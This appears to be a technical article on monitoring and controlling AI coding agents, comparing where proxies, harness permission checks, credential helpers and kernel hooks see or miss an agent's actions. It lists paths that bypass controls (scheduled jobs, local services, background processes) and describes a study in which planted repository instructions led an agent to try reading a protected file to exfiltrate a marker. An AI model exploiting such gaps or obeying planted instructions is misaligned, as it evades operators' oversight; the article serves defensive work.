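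The missed tool calls are harder to interpret. A call over HTTP uses a network connection and a call to a local server writes to a pipe, so the kernel handles both. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that ActPlane's hooks didn't cover these channels. Logging may also explain part of the result. ActPlane's kernel code reports an event only when it matches a rule, so guardscope would presumably score an action as bypassed if a hook evaluated it but no rule matched.

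This run also probably did not test whether ActPlane can stop an operation before it happens. ActPlane ran in tracepoint mode, and its denial consisted of killing a process as it started. According to the documentation for ActPlane's loader, refusing an operation beforehand requires a kernel with eBPF security hooks enabled.

An operator should accordingly ask a vendor for the list of hooks, and test at least one action for each.

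### Does combining controls help?

Toyoda and colleagues argue that combining controls below the kernel level adds information about actions but doesn't extend coverage. Their evidence is that five paths bypass every such design:

- operations by the harness's own process
- local services that act or relay
- jobs handed to a scheduler or daemon
- background processes that outlive their tool call
- requests from a tool server back to the harness

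Combining designs does not cover a path that none of them checks alone. The runs are consistent with this, since adding an MCP proxy to harness permissions left the same eight actions unchecked. But the workload exercised only the first of the five paths.

The argument is too strong as a general claim, and the derived outcomes contradict it. Controls inside the harness leave nine paths bypassed, and forced egress with all tool servers proxied leaves seven. Using both would leave only the five listed above, because the harness would check in-process tools and dispatched subprocesses while forced egress prevented direct connections. Four other paths would still depend on the set-up. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test this combination, since their only combined design has no forced egress.

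The reported outcomes for that combined design also look too pessimistic. An MCP proxy on its own may check a resource request, but the outcome becomes "bypassed" once harness permissions are added. Adding a check in the harness shouldn't stop the proxy from evaluating the same message.

Even the count of five is disputable. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's file tools as an example of operations by the harness's own process, but Claude Code's permission rules can refuse a call to one of those tools before any file operation occurs. An MCP proxy can also read a tool server's request to the harness, so coverage of that path should depend on the set-up, as it does for resource requests. That leaves three paths on which later effects escape these checks: local services, scheduled jobs and background processes.

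An operator can sometimes prevent an action that no control can check. For example, an agent can't submit a job to the Docker daemon if its sandbox has no access to the daemon's socket. guardscope lists some sandboxes among the designs inside the harness but leaves their effects out of the derived outcomes, so it may understate the protection those products give.

The most useful combination puts one check in the harness and another in the kernel. On the same workload, harness permissions checked the seven tool calls and ActPlane checked seven of the other eight actions. If those results add up, the two together would check 14 of the 15 actions, missing only the UDP message, which forced egress would prevent. This estimate combines three separate runs, and nobody has shown that the controls work together without interfering. It also covers only the actions in the workload.

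### Where shims and credential helpers fit

guardscope's designs don't include PATH interceptors or credential helpers. The placements here are the author's derivation from how the two mechanisms work, not measured results.

A PATH interceptor's coverage depends on how a program is started. It can check a program whether it is a dispatched subprocess, the harness's own code starts it directly, or a background process starts it later. Each of these outcomes would be "depends", because the usual conditions about names and `PATH` still apply. A shim might have caught some of the process starts that bypassed the harness permissions in the runs, so it can add coverage below the kernel level. It would miss the file writes and, usually, scheduled jobs.

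A credential helper can act on any Git login over HTTPS, however it starts, including a push from a background process. It controls the token, not the push itself, so a refusal is better described as "prevented" than "checked", and later uses of a token it has released count as "bypassed".

An egress proxy also doesn't exactly match guardscope's forced-egress designs, because a proxy with an allowlist would check some of the actions that those designs prevent.

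### Limits of the measurements

The workload covers four of the 15 paths and none of the outcomes marked "depends", so Toyoda and colleagues had to derive the rest. For most placements, they tested only one product, so another kernel control could cover more or less than ActPlane.

guardscope measures whether a control evaluates an action, not whether it decides correctly. A proxy that allowed every call would score as well as one with a careful policy. The replayed actions can't adapt either, whereas a real agent may respond to a refusal by trying another tool.

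The kernel record is also an imperfect source of truth. Tracee uses eBPF, and Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) describes limits on what eBPF programs can record. For example, they have 512 bytes of working space, but a Linux file path can be up to 4,096 bytes long, so developers need workarounds to capture long paths. This probably did not affect a fixed test with known targets, but it matters more when monitoring unpredictable work.

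*Beyond Guardrails*, a smaller study by Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa, addresses part of what replay leaves out by testing a live model in three configurations of one agent system. The permissive configuration gave the model all its tools, the restricted one removed several tools without changing the sandbox, and the hardened one blocked access to a protected file and a test server. A repository file contained instructions for the agent to read a marker from the protected file and send it to the server.

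| Configuration | Direct test could read the marker | Direct test could reach the server | Agent obtained the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Restricted tools | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 10 |
| Hardened | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 10 |

Removing tools did not change how often the agent obtained the marker. The hardened configuration prevented the agent from obtaining it, even though the agent tried to read the file in eight of ten runs. No agent sent the correct marker to the server in the main runs, but one did in a later replay under the permissive configuration.

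The rates are very uncertain because they come from one small model and ten runs per configuration. Silva and colleagues give a 95% interval of 31% to 83% for the first two configurations. But the direct tests support the conclusion that removing a tool from the model doesn't remove the corresponding access from its processes.

### The six actions against every control

The table below applies the same reasoning to the example task. It assumes each control works and the agent uses the route described at the start. Forced egress covers the whole agent, including any local tool server, and the egress proxy terminates TLS. The PATH interceptor covers every command by name, and the credential-attaching proxy handles only the code-hosting service. "Missed" means the action takes effect without reaching the control.

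| Control | 1. Read the issue | 2. Edit a file | 3. Install a package | 4. Run the tests | 5. Push the branch | 6. Open the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP proxy | Sees the call and result; misses the server's own connection | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Harness permission check or hook | Sees the tool and arguments | Sees the path and new text | Sees the command; misses the install script | Sees the command; misses what the test code does | Sees the command; misses the commits | Sees the command |
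| Egress proxy | Sees a local server's request; misses a remote server's | Missed | Sees requests sent through it; prevents direct connections | Sees requests sent through it; prevents direct connections | Sees the Git request | Sees the API request |
| PATH interceptor | Missed | Missed | Sees the package manager's arguments; misses the script's own code | Sees the test runner's arguments; misses the test code | Sees Git's arguments | Sees the client's arguments |
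| Credential helper | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Sees the host, and the repository if configured; can prevent the push by withholding the token | Missed |
| Credential-attaching proxy | Missed if the server has its own token | Missed | Missed | Sees only requests to the hosting service | Sees the repository, operation and branches | Sees the API request |
| Kernel hooks | See a local process or connection; miss the tool's name | See the file and process; miss the purpose | See the script's file operations, processes and connections | See the same for the test code | See Git start and connect; miss the encrypted content | See the client start and connect; miss the encrypted content |

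The file edit reaches only the harness check and the kernel hooks. An operator who adds more proxies will learn more about actions 5 and 6 but nothing about action 2. Only the kernel hooks cover what the install script and the tests do to local files, so an operator without those hooks has to rely on a sandbox to limit the damage.

### Joining the records

When several controls log one task, an investigator must work out which entries belong to the same action. The most reliable method is to match them by an identifier that travels with the request. Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves the keys `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` in the `_meta` field for this purpose, using a standard format for tracing requests across services. Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* guarantees that the official Ruby library passes these keys on unchanged.

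In action 1, the harness would create a trace identifier, log it with the model's tool call, and put it in `_meta`. The MCP proxy would log the same identifier with its decision, and the tool server could include it in its own records. Similarly, guardscope's controls repeat an identifier that they receive in the request rather than from their configuration, so guardscope can detect a made-up one.

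Outside MCP, connecting the records takes more steps. In action 3, the harness can record the trace identifier with the process ID of the shell it starts. Kernel records of child processes then connect the package manager and its install script to that shell. The harness can also put the identifier in the environment for a PATH interceptor to log. A typical package download doesn't carry the identifier, so the investigator has to match the egress proxy's entry by destination and time.

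An identifier in the environment is only as trustworthy as the processes that can read and change it. A separate credential issued by a proxy for each session is a more reliable identifier, because the agent must present it to get anything done. The credential identifies the session but not the individual tool call.

Where no identifier exists, software can try to infer the match. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a system that links a command in the agent's log to a process in the operating system's record only if exactly one observed process fits. The paper argues that a wrong link can do more damage than a missing one, since it may blame one agent for another's action.

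That rule still fails if the record is incomplete. Suppose two agents run `npm test` at about the same time and the monitor misses one of the processes. The remaining process then looks like a unique match for both commands. Wong and Chen found this kind of false match in their tests. Their portable collector checks for processes at intervals, so it can miss a short-lived one. It also increased the median running time of three test workloads by 62% to 409%.

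*AgentBouncer* avoids much of this reconstruction by linking each system call to its tool call while the tool is running, when the source is still known. For controls that log separately, an unmatched entry is worth investigating rather than discarding. If a tool call appears in the kernel record but not in the control's log, guardscope reports it as a finding, because either the log is incomplete or the action did not pass through the control.
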